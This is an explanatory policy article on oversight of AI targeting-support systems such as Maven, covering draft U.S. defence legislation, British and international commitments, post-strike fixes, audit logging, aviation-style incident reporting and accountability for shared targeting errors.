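The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to write policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to engage. The policy would have to cover testing, training, override controls and records that auditors can trace. Another section sets a goal of putting new models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, so the new safeguards would have to work within that schedule.

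Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the extension would be a "big change". He said planning used to involve many people with different expertise who checked one another, whereas an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the limits as the software improves.

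The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require ways for operators to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft does not address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether urgent need could still excuse a system from review.

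None of this was law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day and that differences remained. The final act may keep, weaken or drop any provision in the committees' drafts.

### British policy and international promises

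Britain's rules do not have this gap. JSP 936, a directive the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including both targeting assistants and armed drones. Like the American directive, it is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. Article 57, however, is part of a treaty that binds Britain.

British targeting doctrine also has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise, as Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. A lawful strike might still break up a coalition or lead local people to stop helping an army. The second adviser usefully slows a fast system, since no formula answers the policy question. But if both advisers work from the same file, they are no better than one at catching an outdated record.

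International commitments on military AI are mostly voluntary. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that nearly 60 states have endorsed. It explicitly includes decision-support systems and calls for trained users, methods that auditors can examine and oversight by senior officials. The United States asked other countries to accept these principles for decision support, though its own directive left such systems out. Support for such texts has since weakened. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new declaration, and the United States and China did not. The long-running talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so even a treaty might not cover a program that only recommends targets.

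The commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer but differ in scope. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate committee's draft would write the American commitment into law by prohibiting AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. A statement that about 60 states endorsed in Seoul in 2024 is broader. It calls for human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. That wording covers AI-written briefings, but the statement is not binding and China did not endorse it.

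### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included Feldstein, who had already criticised how commanders used the software in Iran, and speakers from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but no Pentagon official.

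The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. This describes who has the authority to decide, so it is consistent with the witnesses' doubt that this person has the time and evidence to find a mistake. By the Pentagon's description, an officer who approves a file after 20 seconds has still made the decision. Congress could test the assurance by asking for the median review time, the share of reviewers who opened the original image, and the number of recommendations they rejected.

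### What changed after Minab, and whether AI can check AI

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike on the school. The system can now review the intelligence behind a target again, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

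The new public sources are probably the most valuable of these changes, because they do not depend on the military's own records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fixed targets have outdated entries, and a checking program finds 80% of the outdated entries that its sources could reveal. If public sources could reveal all 20, the program would find 16. If it could read only the military's databases, and 15 of the 20 entries agreed with everything else stored there, it would find only four of the 20. An officer who sees only a mark reading "intelligence rechecked" could not tell which check had been done.

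The program will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct entries, staff with public sources would get 65 flags, of which 16 are real errors. At half an hour each, they could review all the flags in about 33 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full list. That is a gain as long as nobody treats the other 935 targets as verified, since four of them are still wrong. An enemy may also list a command post as a clinic on a public map, so staff should respond to a flag by getting a new image rather than automatically removing the entry.

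A second AI model is a weaker check than a second source, because the model may read the same stale entry or, as the research on correlated errors suggests, make similar mistakes to the first.

Maven also cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases, so a flag that stays inside Maven could be lost, like the analyst's 2019 note. Each confirmed error needs to go to whoever owns the record, with a deadline for correcting it. Every other system that uses the record should show the target as disputed until the record is corrected. A flagged target should also stay off the strike list until an officer has recorded what new evidence resolved the doubt.

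The Yeshiva World doesn't say how many outdated records the new checks have found, and it reports that some defence officials still fear similar errors. The military could measure the improvement by running the revised system on the target files as they stood on 27 February, using only public sources that existed then, and counting how many known errors it flags. Flagging only the Minab school would be weak evidence of improvement, because the designers knew about that case when they made the changes.

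### What an investigator needs

After an accident, staff correct the database, engineers update the software and witnesses start to remember what they have since read. Investigators therefore need records that the system saved at the time. In the case of the supposed barracks, these would be the most useful:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The screen as each person saw it | Whether the lawyer could see that the entry was ten years old |
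| Software version, model and settings | Whether an update or a filter changed the recommendation |
| Date and origin of every input | Whether the ranking and the harm estimate used the same entry |
| Files opened and time spent | Whether the analyst looked at the new image |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Who dismissed a warning, and on what evidence |
| Messages after approval | Whether anyone learned of the workshop in time to cancel |

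Because a language model's answers vary, the log has to include the question, the documents the model received and the full answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the model's written reasoning preserved. That reasoning may give investigators leads, but it is weaker evidence than the inputs because it does not always include what influenced the answer. The contract should also require that retired models remain available for testing. Maven had replaced Claude within months of the first strikes on Iran, and investigators would need the old version to test how it would have ranked a target.

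Commands should keep the same records for near-misses. Suppose staff catch 49 of every 50 errors that come from a faulty database. On average, they will catch 49 errors before the first wrong strike, and a command that investigates only strikes will miss all 49 warnings. The false report about the Chinese ship was a warning of this kind, but the public learned the details from anonymous sources.

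CSET recommends that an officer in each unit document AI failures and user mistakes, much as the armed services already do for accidents. The House draft would create a department-wide reporting programme. It covers cases in which a system could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not. For certain incidents, it would require proof that a fix works before the system returns to use.

### What aviation does differently

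Aviation separates accident investigation from punishment. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. The NTSB investigates civil accidents in the United States but does not regulate airlines or work for them. Its official reports on probable cause cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies and crews have less reason to dispute every finding.

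The American system for confidential reports grew out of a failure much like the loss of the note about the Minab school. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

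The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA collects the reports and removes the names because pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the regulator, which could take away their licences. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs, but a single good report can reveal that it exists.

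The House draft would protect anyone who reports an AI incident in good faith from retaliation for the report itself. The draft would be stronger if the reports went to an office outside the chain of command, as NASA is for aviation safety reports, because an analyst who has let a wrong target through has little reason to tell the commander who writes their evaluation.

Armed forces already use parts of this approach. When an American military aircraft crashes, a safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate legal investigation gathers evidence that the services can publish or use in disciplinary proceedings. The Minab inquiry was less independent because Central Command kept the report.

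Airline investigators can usually visit the wreckage, but military investigators may have no access to enemy territory, and they cannot publish every detail of how a sensor works. These constraints are reasons to keep part of a report secret, but they do not justify making commanders who are still choosing targets wait months for its lessons. An outside board could issue urgent safety recommendations within days, as the NTSB often does, and leave blame for later.

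### Who is responsible for a shared error?

Suppose the army bombs the workshop. The analyst relied on the database, the lawyer relied on the analyst, and the commander relied on both. Each can truthfully say that checking the building's current use was somebody else's job.

International law attributes the conduct of all soldiers to their state, so the victims' government can hold the state responsible without proving which officer made the mistake. States often pay without admitting fault. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down.

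Criminal guilt is much harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent, although some judges have accepted recklessness, and an honest mistake involves neither. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal against an investigation. It thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible for a target others had chosen, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because "they were provided with wrong information by officials of another agency". By that reasoning, if everyone involved trusts information from someone else, an attack can kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime.

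The reasoning is fair to people who had no cause for doubt, but it is less convincing when someone saw a warning and overrode it. Whether the override was reckless depends on how specific the warning was, how many other targets had the same warning, and how long a check would have taken, so the log of overrides is very important.

People can be disciplined for careless work that no court would treat as a war crime. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook it for another building, and 42 people died. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Such penalties tend to fall on the people nearest the mistake.

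Suppliers are hard to sue. Relatives of the *Vincennes* victims sued the companies that built Aegis, and an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat. A buyer who wants to hold a software company responsible for hidden faults therefore has to write that into the contract, for example with a term that withholds payment until the company corrects them.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI, which would prevent people from shifting the blame to one another. But the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that a person in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failures of a machine they could barely control. An officer with 20 seconds to decide and no access to the original image would be held accountable despite having little real control over the decision.

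It would be fairer to attach a name to each check as well as to the final decision. The file would record who established the building's current use, when, and from what evidence. The owner of the database would answer for leaving a known error uncorrected, and the commander for approving an incomplete file. If no name appears beside "current use", the commander can see before the strike that nobody has checked it.
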